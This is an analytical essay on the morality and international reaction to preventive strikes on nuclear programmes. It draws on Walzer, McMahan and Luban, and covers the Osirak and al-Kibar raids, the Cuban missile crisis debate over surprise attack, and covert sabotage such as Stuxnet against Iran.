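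Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, defended the Six Day War differently, arguing that the blockade was already an act of war, so it no longer mattered who had fired first. Opinio Juris' *Does the Six Day War Support "Elongated" Imminence?* (2013) concludes that other states' reactions to the war are weak evidence of whether the law accepts early self-defence. This weakens the moral argument less than the legal one. As Walzer points out, the Israeli cabinet was still debating whether to fight after 22 May, and a state that starts the killing has to justify doing so even if it already had grounds for war.

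Nearly any state with a growing rival can meet the third condition, so in practice Walzer's test depends on intent and preparation. An estimated 20% chance of attack might rest on the actions of a leader who has announced a war and is fitting warheads to missiles, or on guesses about who will govern the country in ten years. The expected deaths are the same, but Walzer could accept a strike only in the first case. He does not say how large a threat is "sufficient", and he admits that his formula leaves a lot to human judgement. Some strategists would call a bid for AI dominance aggression in itself, which would make the test much easier to meet.

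### Who the 500 are

Walzer's worry about peaceful soldiers raises the harder question of whether people who have not yet done wrong can ever be legitimate targets. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), starts by observing that all defence is preventive, since nobody can defend themselves against harm they have already suffered. An imminent attack is usually, but not always, more certain than a distant one.

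McMahan imagines that you have an illness that will paralyse you in about a week. An old enemy tells you he will kill you while you are helpless, and you find the plan worked out in his diary. The police don't believe you, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks killing the enemy now is justified if it is the only way to save yourself.

McMahan then imagines a five-year-old whose rare combination of genes gives him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. Many people would reluctantly agree to confine the boy for life, but McMahan argues that this would wrong him and that society would owe him compensation, because he has done nothing to lose his rights. Probability can't explain why the boy's case differs from that of the man with the diary, since the boy is at least as likely to kill.

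McMahan explains the justification for attacking first in terms of liability. A person is liable to attack when he has forfeited his right not to be attacked through his own conduct. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan contrasts this with a justification of necessity, which allows a defender to harm innocent people to prevent something much worse. A defender may kill several liable attackers to save one victim, but if he deliberately kills innocent people as a means of saving others, he must save substantially more people than he kills.

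The leaders who plan a war are liable, but a preventive strike usually hits other people. In 2006 McMahan thought that most of the soldiers it killed would be innocent or barely liable. In the later essay he is readier to hold soldiers liable, provided that they chose to join the army, that they would obey an order to fight, and that their government will order them into an unjust war unless somebody stops it. He compares them to a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of her own. A pedestrian who can survive only by killing her may do so, because she chose to drive, knowing that it carried a small risk to others.

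One objection is that this makes a soldier's liability depend on luck. Two soldiers on opposite sides may have enlisted for the same decent reasons and differ only in what their governments secretly plan. McMahan replies that luck alone never makes a soldier liable, because the soldier must also have chosen to join and be ready to obey. This reply isn't fully satisfying, because the soldier on the other side also chose to join and would also obey.

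In the constructed case, the justification depends heavily on who the 500 are. The defender has to show that he will save many more people than he kills if they are cleaners, conscripts who never chose to serve and families living nearby, but not if they are commanders and weapons designers knowingly preparing an unjust attack. McMahan thinks that only "near-apocalyptic" harms, once discounted for uncertainty, could justify a preventive war on grounds of necessity alone, but he has in mind a war with extensive casualties. Here the strike kills 500 people and prevents 10,000 expected deaths, a ratio of twenty to one, which might be enough. His argument is therefore stronger against a long air campaign than against a single raid.

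McMahan treats the Osirak raid as a strong candidate for a justified preventive attack. Iraq had plenty of oil and little need for a reactor, and it had remained formally at war with Israel since 1949. McMahan also says that the raid caused no casualties, and he calls the absence of innocent victims an important feature of the case, but a French technician died, and most accounts add ten Iraqi soldiers. The raid therefore needs a justification of necessity for at least one death. That is harder to establish than the case McMahan makes, though it may still be possible.

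McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice. A state's future conduct is harder to predict than that of the man with the diary, because it depends on many officials who want different things rather than on one person's plan. McMahan points to the forecasts in last year's newspapers as a reason to doubt such predictions.

### Error, retaliation and precedent

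The constructed case assumes that the strike makes an attack less likely. The strike could instead make an attack more likely, if the rival decides that it needs the weapon even more. Suppose the strike will either cut the chance of an attack to 10% or raise it to 30%. The strike would then save lives on average only if the government is more than 52.5% sure of the better outcome.

Retaliation can also make striking worse than waiting. If the strike has a one-in-ten chance of provoking a separate war that kills 100,000 people, that risk adds 10,000 expected deaths and raises the total for striking to 20,500.

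A government strikes when its estimate of the danger is high, and some estimates are high because the analysts were wrong. It therefore cannot assume that its overestimates and underestimates will cancel out. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist.

The harm from setting a precedent is harder to quantify, but it need not be large to matter. If the strike encouraged other states to launch nineteen more, each killing 500 people for no benefit, those deaths would cancel the whole gain. In *Preventive War* (2016; first published in English in 2004), the legal philosopher David Luban asks what would happen if every state followed the same rule. He rejects a general right to wage preventive war because it would make wars too frequent and too routine.

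McMahan, citing Luban, adds that rivals such as India and Pakistan would be like Fearon's two gunslingers, each more tempted to strike first because it fears the other will. By the arithmetic of the constructed case, each side would need to see only a little over a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack to justify striking first, and each side's fear would raise the other's estimate.

Luban nevertheless allows an exception for serious threats from "rogue states", roughly those with a record of aggression that are building the means for more. The danger must come from the target's deliberate actions, and a threat to the attacker's standard of living does not count. Because few states would qualify, this rule should lead to few wars.

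It is hard to decide which states qualify. The Bush administration's main charges against Iraq were that it had terrible weapons, had recently fought aggressive wars and made threats. McMahan notes that these charges also applied to the United States. Most people believe their own country's threats are justified and their enemies' are not, so somebody other than the attacker would need to apply Luban's exception. The philosopher Henry Shue (2005) reads Luban as largely defending Bush's policy. That seems a little harsh, since Luban rejects a general right, but it shows how much depends on who defines a rogue state.

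### Making the attacker answerable

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose an institution that would permit a preventive attack only if the attacker first signed a contract with a diverse group of states and presented its evidence to the UN Security Council. The attacker would also have to accept an impartial review afterwards, and would face sanctions if the reviewers found that it had misrepresented the facts or used disproportionate force. States that had wrongly opposed the attack could face sanctions too.

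A powerful state might refuse to pay compensation, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest making it deposit assets in advance, as the agreements that ended the US–Iran hostage crisis in 1981 did. Under their 2004 proposal, if the UN Security Council blocked the attack, the government could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would conduct its own reviews. The UN's High-level Panel, writing later that year, offered no such alternative.

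In the hypothetical case, reviewers could establish whether the programme existed, whether the strike killed 500 people or 5,000, and whether the government had reported its intelligence honestly. They could not check the estimated 20% chance of attack, because the absence of an attack would be just as consistent with a 2% chance. Reviewers are therefore more likely to catch a government that invents a weapon than one that exaggerates how likely its rival is to use it.

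Banta (2018) calls this approach "cosmopolitan preventive war" because it gives equal moral weight to people in every country, including the one under attack. He also applies the label to a similar scheme by the political scientist Michael Doyle. McMahan, in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, agrees with most of Doyle's proposals but says Doyle largely overlooks a moral constraint, which McMahan links to the idea of a "responsible party". The same objection applies to Buchanan and Keohane, because a fair hearing may improve the evidence for a strike without making a conscript responsible for his government's plans.

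### Is surprise a separate wrong?

A government that argues its case in public before attacking gives up surprise. American officials had to choose between the two in October 1962, after discovering Soviet missile sites in Cuba. When President Kennedy's advisers first met on 16 October, most favoured bombing the sites without warning. Kennedy worried that if he told even America's allies, the Soviets would find out and might arm the missiles.

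Tierney's *Pearl Harbor in Reverse* (2007) uses Kennedy's secret recordings to trace how his advisers came to compare the plan with Japan's 1941 attack. Marshall Carter, deputy director of the CIA, first raised the comparison that evening as a practical warning that a surprise strike would only be the beginning. The next day his superior, John McCone, turned it into a moral argument. He wrote that the United States should not have to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment", and proposed giving Moscow 24 hours to start removing the missiles. On 18 October George Ball, under secretary of state, said that striking without warning was conduct one might expect of the Soviet Union.

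Popular accounts give the credit to the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, who supposedly said that a surprise strike would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". The line comes from Theodore Sorensen, a Kennedy aide, and Tierney could not find it in the transcript of the meeting. Sorensen also described a note in which Robert Kennedy wrote that he now knew how Tojo, Japan's prime minister, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. Nobody has found the note. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) accepts that he wrote it but interprets it literally, since he was then arguing for an invasion. Tierney believes the analogy later helped change Robert Kennedy's mind.

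Tierney concludes that the comparison was sufficient to make the president reject an unannounced strike, which removed the most attractive military option and pushed him towards a naval blockade. The recordings are good evidence that officials took the comparison seriously, because they used it in private. It is harder to prove that the comparison was sufficient from about a dozen mentions in a week when the same people were also worried about escalation. In his abstract, Tierney says more cautiously that the analogy "contributed" to the decision.

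The analogy was not very close. Cuba and the Soviet Union already thought an American attack quite likely, and the Kennedy administration had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles the year before with few scruples. Surprise is also common in war, and Walzer argues that a hunted person may surprise a pursuer who has announced that he will kill them. If a strike is justified, warning people an hour beforehand does little to help those it kills.

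The complaint is stronger when the attacker has not given its rival a chance to meet its demands. A strike is necessary only if peaceful means would fail, and an ultimatum is one way to find out. But an ultimatum also gives the rival time to hide equipment or prepare its missiles, so a government may reasonably decide that the risk is too great. Kennedy accepted that risk when he announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw US missiles from Turkey.

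## How did the world react when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria?

Israel gave Iraq no ultimatum before bombing the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. It had spent years pressing Iraq's nuclear suppliers, France and Italy, to stop helping, and it had probably tried sabotage. In April 1979 a bomb wrecked reactor parts awaiting shipment in France, and most accounts blame the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. France carried on with the project. In the 1981 raid, eight Israeli F-16s flew about 1,600 km to the site near Baghdad and dropped sixteen bombs in under two minutes. They destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

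### What the reactor could do

Osirak was a 40-megawatt research reactor that ran on uranium enriched to 93%, pure enough for a bomb. Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, described two ways Iraq could have misused it at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). Iraq could have removed the fuel and extracted the enriched uranium, or it could have surrounded the core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium to make perhaps 8 kg of plutonium a year, the amount the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Eklund thought inspectors would catch either attempt, because they counted the fuel elements and could see a blanket of that size. France had delivered only about 12 kg of uranium, and inspectors had found all of it in place in January.

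Eklund was describing what Iraq could do under inspection. Iraq might instead have collected more fuel and then expelled the inspectors, but France would presumably have stopped supplying fuel, and French staff were due to supervise the site for ten years. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the damaged reactor in 1982, thought that collecting enough plutonium there would have taken decades. But Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told the US Senate that the inspections missed the most sensitive facilities. Eklund replied that Richter had never inspected Osirak.

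Israel announced the raid the next day. In a statement included in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), it claimed that the reactor was designed to make bombs for use against Israel and that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had said so. It also said that the reactor would start up in early July or early September, and that Israel had to act before then because bombing it later would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad.

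Amos Yadlin flew one of the F-16s that bombed Iraq's reactor and later ran Israeli military intelligence. In *The Begin Doctrine*, a March 2018 essay for the Tel Aviv think tank INSS, he writes that a reactor is easiest to attack at an early stage, when few outsiders would accept the attack, but that "by the time legitimacy arrives, attack is not an option".

Several details of Israel's case were wrong. Its statement wrongly said that no foreign experts had been hurt. Prime Minister Menachem Begin claimed that the bombs had also destroyed a secret chamber 40 metres underground, a depth that Israel soon corrected to four metres. Eklund replied that inspectors knew this space well. It held the machinery for the control rods, and its concrete and steel ceiling made it useless for producing plutonium. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Raid on reactor heats up Israel's election politics*,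 Israel's Foreign Ministry reportedly told its embassies to stop quoting Saddam's alleged threat. An analyst at the US Congressional Research Service also cast doubt on the fallout risk, judging that bombing a running reactor was very unlikely to cause lethal exposure in Baghdad.

These mistakes hurt Begin's credibility, but they don't settle how long Iraq would have needed to build a bomb, which Israel's own officials disagreed about. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material and wanted to keep looking for a peaceful solution. Begin acted on a worst case of one to two years. The cabinet had approved the attack by ten votes to six in October 1980, after ministers disagreed mainly over how other countries would react.

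Begin's government then made the decision a policy, declaring that Israel would "under no circumstances" allow an enemy "to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people". Begin called the raid a precedent for every future Israeli government, and the policy became known as the Begin doctrine. It does not require an attack to be imminent, only that a country Israel considers an enemy is trying to acquire such weapons.

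Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor three weeks before an election. JTA's *Israel raid becomes tangled in election campaign politics* reported that the opposition Labor Party accused Begin's Likud of timing the attack for votes, while Begin attacked Labor's leader, Shimon Peres, for having opposed it. Likud won by one seat. The journalist Dan Perry considers the raid crucial to that result, which is plausible, though many other factors could also have decided such a close election. The cabinet vote eight months before the raid suggests that Begin did not attack Iraq to win an election. The campaign may still explain why he claimed responsibility so quickly. Yadlin says the government had decided not to take responsibility, and that Begin changed course "apparently due to the upcoming elections".

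### Condemnation without punishment

On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The Council strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from such attacks or threats of them. It also considered the raid a serious threat to the IAEA's whole inspection system, and noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and satisfied the inspectors, while Israel had not joined the treaty. The Council affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, said that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress", and urged Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA.

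The Council imposed no sanctions and did not specify an amount for the redress. Iraq had wanted military and economic sanctions, but France reportedly started talks on a milder text to avoid an American veto, according to JTA's *Security Council seeking consensus statement on Israeli raid*. Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz, who studied the declassified files for the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, found that Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed condemning Israel harshly but not punishing it. President Reagan approved this strategy on 12 June, according to the University of Maryland's *The Osirak Air Raid*.

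Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted to go further and favoured a resolution demanding inspection of Israel's reactor at Dimona, according to the catalogue summary of a cable from Israel's ambassador in Washington, Evron (1981). The final resolution included a version of that demand but no means of enforcing it. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Council that the raid had "shocked" her government and that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy. She added that nothing had weakened America's commitment to Israel.

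A unanimous vote shows what governments were willing to say in public. According to UN Security Council records, one delegate had earlier mentioned the suggestion that some members "deplore publicly what we privately condone or even applaud", before explaining why the delegate's own government thought the raid wrong. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, also defended her condemnation in private correspondence. When a member of the public wrote to her that the raid broke no law because Iraq and Israel had been at war since 1948, she replied in a letter from 10 Downing Street (1981) that Iraq had not taken part in active hostilities with Israel for some years. Israel's defenders also cited an existing conflict in the case of Iran in 2025, but they could point to much more recent fighting.

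The most tangible American penalty was a delay in delivering aircraft. Israel had bought its F-16s on condition that it used them only for self-defence. On 10 June Haig told Congress that "a substantial violation" of the agreement "may have occurred", and the administration held back four F-16s due two days later, according to JTA's *Focus on Issues*. Reagan was expected to decide in mid-July whether to release them, but he extended the suspension indefinitely after Israel bombed Palestinian positions in Beirut, killing about 300 civilians by the Lebanese count. Haig made resuming deliveries depend on calm in Lebanon, according to JTA's *Haig decision on F-16s based on objective reality*.

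By the time Reagan lifted the suspension in August, it covered fourteen F-16s and two F-15s. The administration never decided whether Israel had broken the agreement. Haig acknowledged in JTA's *Israeli envoy denies deal was made to lift embargo on planes* that it had neither sought nor received a promise of better behaviour. He said the delay had expressed American "discomfort", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*. Part of this mild penalty was for the bombing of Beirut, so the two-month delay overstates how severely the United States punished Israel for Osirak.

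Reagan's view was softer than his government's vote. At a press conference on 16 June (transcript in Jewish Virtual Library's *Ronald Reagan Administration*, 1981), he condemned the raid and said he would have welcomed a chance to intervene with France, but he thought Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". The raid surprised his administration, although Carter's officials had received clear signs that Israel might attack. Pulcini and Rabinowitz found that the mood in Washington softened as officials discovered these earlier warnings.

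The IAEA reacted more severely. Eklund told the Council that Israel had in effect attacked the inspection system by acting as though its findings were worthless. The agency's board condemned the raid within a week, and in September its member states suspended technical aid to Israel. A year later they rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States walked out in protest. It withheld its full participation from the agency until February 1983. This lasted about five months, more than twice as long as it had withheld aircraft from Israel.

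France lost an engineer and a large export project in the strike on Iraq's reactor. It maintained that the reactor was for research and agreed in principle to help rebuild it. The talks collapsed in 1984, partly because Iraq was at war with Iran and struggling to pay. Israel agreed to compensate the engineer's family.

The raid also hurt the United States, which had not ordered it. Three weeks afterwards, CIA (1981) analysts judged that it had dealt "a hard blow" to Washington's ability to unite Arab states against the Soviet Union or bring them to talks with Israel. This was an early forecast, but it describes diplomatic damage separate from the aircraft suspension, since Arab governments could blame the United States as well as Israel.

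American opinion of the Osirak raid became much more favourable after the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. That June Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, gave the Israeli general who had commanded the air force in 1981 a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the war easier. Bill Clinton said in 2005 that the raid had been "a really good thing". The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes how observers came to see the attack as a success for non-proliferation before opinion began to swing back. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait had changed their minds, since nobody had shown in the meantime that Osirak had been about to produce a bomb.

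### Did the raid deny Iraq a bomb?

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 or when it fired missiles at Israel the following year. Yadlin adds that wars and other crises made the delay longer than any technical estimate would have predicted. This is a real argument for delay, because a government that sets a programme back a few years may gain more time than that. But Israel could not have planned on the Gulf War, and Iraq's lack of a bomb does not by itself show that it would have had one without the raid.

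Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on Iraqi sources that earlier writers lacked and concludes instead that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before June 1981 and that the attack triggered one. Earlier efforts had drifted without a firm decision to build a bomb. After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a prominent physicist he had been detaining, to lead secret work on enriching uranium. According to *Operation Opera Redux*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, Saddam increased the number of scientists and the funding tenfold.

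The attack did make Iraq's task harder. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium itself, which Braut-Hegghammer describes as a more difficult and time-consuming route, and the new programme was grossly inefficient. Even so, she concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. UN inspectors uncovered the enrichment work in the summer of 1991, just as American officials were praising the raid for stopping Iraq.

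How much time the raid gained depends on how long Iraq would otherwise have taken to get a bomb. In Begin's worst case, Iraq could have had one by about 1982, so the raid gained nearly a decade. Saguy's estimate was that Iraq would have had the material between about 1986 and 1991, so the raid might have gained anywhere from almost no time to about five years. If Wilson was right about the plutonium and Braut-Hegghammer about Saddam's intentions, the raid probably brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

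Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is better suited to the question because it concerns what Iraqis decided and when, while the case for the raid rests mainly on what did not happen. But Iraqi scientists who say their work was peaceful until Israel attacked have reputations to protect. Wilson Center files also show that American diplomats told Italy in 1979 of their "strong belief" that Iraq was seeking a nuclear capability. The war with Iran gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, and Iranian jets had bombed the same site in September 1980. Still, the secret programme began within months of the Israeli raid, so it is hard to argue that the raid had no influence.

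Iraq's nuclear work also became harder to monitor after the June 1981 strike. Before it, French technicians worked inside the reactor and IAEA inspectors visited it. Afterwards, Iraq hid its work so well that foreign governments missed much of it for years. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. Establishing whether that happens in general would require comparing more countries.

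### The Syrian reactor nobody would discuss

In the spring of 2007 Israeli officials showed the Americans photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The photographs appeared to show a reactor like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea made its plutonium. Another picture, reportedly from the laptop of Syria's atomic energy chief, showed him with a scientist from Yongbyon. Syria had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but had not told the IAEA about the building.

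Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the suspected reactor in Syria. Bush refused and proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. He wrote in his memoirs that the CIA was confident the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, because the agency had not found the other facilities such a programme needs. He did not think he could justify attacking a sovereign state on that basis. After the invasion of Iraq, another war based on disputed intelligence would have been hard to defend.

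Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007 and kept quiet about it. Yadlin, who was head of military intelligence at the time, explains in his INSS essay that Iraq had been busy fighting Iran in 1981 and had no border with Israel, whereas Syria bordered Israel, had missiles and chemical weapons, and was ready for war. If Israel did not boast about the strike, he reasoned, President Bashar al-Assad would have "room for denial" and would not need to retaliate to save face.

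After Israel bombed its reactor, Syria first announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli planes and that the planes had dropped munitions on empty land. Assad later said that the planes had hit an unused military building. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new structure on the site. It complained to the UN that Israel had violated its airspace, but the Security Council passed no resolution. North Korea condemned the raid. Turkey asked why Israeli fuel tanks had fallen on its territory, and most Arab governments said very little.

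Yadlin calls this response "supportive" and attributes it to North Korea's involvement, Syria's concealment of the project, Israel's silence, and Israel's decision to brief key allies beforehand and other important countries afterwards. "Supportive" overstates it. Some governments were probably pleased, but others may have said nothing because they were indifferent or didn't know what had happened.

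American officials published their evidence in April 2008 and said that Israel had destroyed the reactor. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, criticised the United States for withholding the information and Israel for bombing the building before inspectors could see it. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board, which had condemned Israel in 1981 for bombing Iraq's reactor, found Syria in breach of its obligations by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. It referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

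Israel admitted the attack on 21 March 2018, the day Yadlin's essay appeared. By then Syria had been in civil war for seven years, and the Islamic State, a jihadist group, had held the area around the site for part of that time. Yadlin argues that the group might have obtained nuclear material if the reactor had survived. That's possible, assuming Syria would have got the reactor running and then failed to protect or remove its fuel. But this danger played no part in Israel's decision to bomb, since nobody in 2007 foresaw the Islamic State's conquests.

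### What the two raids can and cannot explain

| | Osirak, 1981 | al-Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Israel claimed the raid the next day | Israel stayed silent for more than ten years |
| Target's standing | Treaty member with an inspected, French-built reactor | Treaty member with an undeclared reactor, built with North Korean help |
| Target's reaction | Complained to the Security Council and sought sanctions | Denied that there had been a reactor |
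| Proof available | Inspectors contradicted Israel's account | Photographs, published in 2008; IAEA finding in 2011 |
| American knowledge | Reagan's officials were surprised | Bush had seen the evidence and refused to strike |
| Formal response | Unanimous condemnation, brief aircraft delay, loss of IAEA aid | None against Israel |

Israel escaped serious punishment both in 1981, when it claimed the attack openly, and in 2007, when it stayed silent. The 2007 attack drew less condemnation, but the other factors in the table matter as much as secrecy in explaining why. Syria was hiding a reactor from inspectors, its supplier was North Korea, and Israel had told Washington what it knew. Any of these might have softened the reaction even if Olmert had announced the raid.

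The United States named Israel as the attacker in April 2008, and the Council still did not condemn it. This suggests that official silence was not the only thing protecting Israel, although governments may also have seen little point in reopening a seven-month-old incident that had not led to war.

Syria's denial probably mattered a good deal. Iraq could demand redress in 1981 because it had declared its reactor, whereas Syria could not seek compensation for a reactor it denied having. If Israel had claimed the raid, Assad might still have denied the reactor to avoid admitting that he had broken his treaty obligations, or he might have felt humiliated and retaliated, as Yadlin feared. Separating these explanations would require a case such as an openly claimed attack on a hidden reactor or an unclaimed attack on an inspected one.

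We can learn even less from the two cases about whether secrecy stops the target from rebuilding. Saddam started a secret programme after a public attack, whereas Assad is not known to have replaced al-Kibar. The quiet raid may have given Assad less reason to seek revenge, but Syria was also less able to rebuild. It had relied on North Korea for its reactor and was in civil war less than four years after the raid, while Iraq had trained scientists and oil money in 1981.

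## Does covert sabotage avoid the political cost of an open attack?

Israel's silence about bombing al-Kibar hid little from Washington or Damascus. Sabotage can be easier to hide, because the damage may look like a manufacturing fault. By most accounts, the United States and Israel repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme between about 2007 and 2021. Many of these operations soon became public, yet the Security Council never condemned either country for them.

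### Why states hide their role

The political scientist Austin Carson thinks governments often hide their part in a conflict to stop it from growing. His book *Secret Wars* (2018) describes how an open attack gives hawks in the target country a reason to demand revenge, and how rivals tend to assume the worst about each other's intentions. According to a review in Lawfare, secrecy is supposed to reduce both dangers, because the target's leaders face less pressure to hit back and can see that the attacker cares enough to act but is restrained enough to avoid an open provocation.

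Carson develops the idea in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article about the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. American officials knew but kept quiet because an announcement could have brought demands for war with the Soviet Union. The secret lasted because the target, the United States, helped to keep it, much as Syria helped to conceal the strike on it in 2007.

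The Hudson Institute's review of Carson's *Secret Wars* objects that governments intervene for some political objective other than keeping the conflict limited, and that this objective determines most of what they do. Fear of escalation can therefore explain why a government chose sabotage over bombing, but not why it attacked a nuclear programme at all.

Michael Poznansky, in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), gives more weight to legal appearances. He studied American attempts to overthrow foreign governments and argues that presidents acted covertly when they had no legal excuse to act openly, because a blatant violation would have made the United States look hypocritical and its other commitments less believable. According to Joseph and Malis (2025), the officials who planned the 1954 coup in Guatemala under Eisenhower feared an international backlash and would count the mission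 a success only if they could plausibly deny it. The same reasoning applies to preventive sabotage, because it is as hard to justify legally as a preventive air raid.

Carson and Poznansky differ on who has to be kept in doubt. Limiting escalation requires only that the target's leaders can pretend not to know who attacked them. To avoid looking like a lawbreaker, the attacker must also keep other states unsure, or at least give them no admission to respond to.

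Other states are often fairly sure who was behind a covert attack. In *Grey is the new black* (2018), Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich point out that many covert operations are open secrets. They argue that this "implausible deniability" can be useful because it lets an attacker show what it can do while leaving others unsure how far it will go. According to the intelligence scholarship reviewed in de Buchet's *Crisis of Secrecy* (2025), denials have become less believable mainly because the media and information environment has changed.

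But an attacker can benefit from a denial even if nobody believes it. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes deniability from uncertainty. For example, an attacker that acts through a proxy group can keep disputing how much control it had, even when everybody knows it sponsors the group.

Sabotage can also serve as a threat, but secrecy makes this harder because the target can't comply without knowing who attacked it and what they want. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, suggest that anger can make a target certain who was behind an unclaimed attack, even when third parties with the same information are not. They think anger makes people want someone to blame and leaves them confident on thin evidence. An experiment with 402 people who read about a terrorist attack gave this idea some support. If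 this is right, the target can understand who is threatening it while onlookers remain doubtful. But an angry target is also more likely to want revenge.

### Stuxnet

David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in June 2012 that American and Israeli work on Stuxnet began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. Its main aim was to slow Iran's enrichment of uranium at Natanz, but it was also meant to reassure Israel and persuade it not to start a war. In 2008 Bush had turned down an Israeli request for bunker-busting bombs and instead told the Israelis about new covert work against Iran's nuclear programme.

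Inspectors' records show that Iran took about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service in late 2009 or early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, linked this to Stuxnet. Sanger reported that Obama's officials estimated the worm had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, though he also found sceptics inside the government.

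Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), considers the damage modest and temporary, especially given the time, skill and intelligence the operation required. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), notes that Iran's enrichment capacity grew while the worm was supposedly active, and suggests that the attack may even have helped Iran by alerting it to weaknesses in its security.

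The programme's growth doesn't show that Stuxnet failed, because it might have grown faster without the attack. But the broken centrifuges alone can't easily explain the longest estimates of the delay. Even if every centrifuge had been running, losing one in nine for a whole year would have reduced output by about six weeks' worth. Most of an 18-month delay would have to come from engineers searching for the fault and putting off new installations. That may have happened, although Iran was confident enough to start enriching to 20% in February 2010, while it was still recovering.

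A Belarusian antivirus company found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. By the end of September it had infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran but many in Indonesia, India and other countries. Researchers worked out the target that autumn, and in November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Sanger's account named the American and Israeli governments in 2012. The American government still would not acknowledge the operation, but it investigated a leak about it. In 2016 General James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to lying to the investigators about his contacts with reporters.

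Other governments said very little. Russia's envoy to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, complained in January 2011 that the Stuxnet worm could have caused another Chernobyl at Bushehr, Iran's Russian-built power station, and demanded an investigation. The Security Council, which had condemned the Osirak raid within two weeks, held no vote on Stuxnet.

Secrecy is only one possible explanation for the difference. Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone. Iraq had also satisfied its inspectors, whereas the Security Council had repeatedly ordered Iran to stop enriching and imposed another round of sanctions in the same month that Stuxnet came to light. States that wanted the enrichment stopped had little reason to object to the sabotage, whoever was behind it. The reaction also stayed mild after June 2012, when few governments can have seriously doubted who was responsible. As with al-Kibar, this suggests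 that the lack of a formal admission, or a lack of sympathy for the target, mattered more than real uncertainty about who did it.

Iran appears to have retaliated in kind. In August 2012 a virus wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The following month attackers began overloading the websites of large American banks, a campaign that continued into 2013. American officials blamed Iran for both. A leaked memo from the US National Security Agency, written in April 2013, described the attacks on the banks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. The motive for the Aramco attack is less clear, because a similar virus had hit Iran's own oil industry in April 2012.

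This partly supports Carson's argument. Iran didn't retaliate for Stuxnet with missiles, and both sides kept their attacks below open war. But if the Aramco attack was part of Iran's response, much of the harm fell on an American partner that had no known role in Stuxnet.

### The killings and the explosions at Natanz

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men whom Iran described as nuclear scientists or as linked to its nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. After the fourth man, Natanz official Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, was killed, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton categorically denied any American role in violence inside Iran. The denial put some distance between Washington and Israel, but the United States did not visibly punish its ally. A month later, bombers targeted Israeli embassy staff in New Delhi and Tbilisi. Israel blamed Iran,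 and the New Delhi attack closely resembled the one on Ahmadi Roshan.

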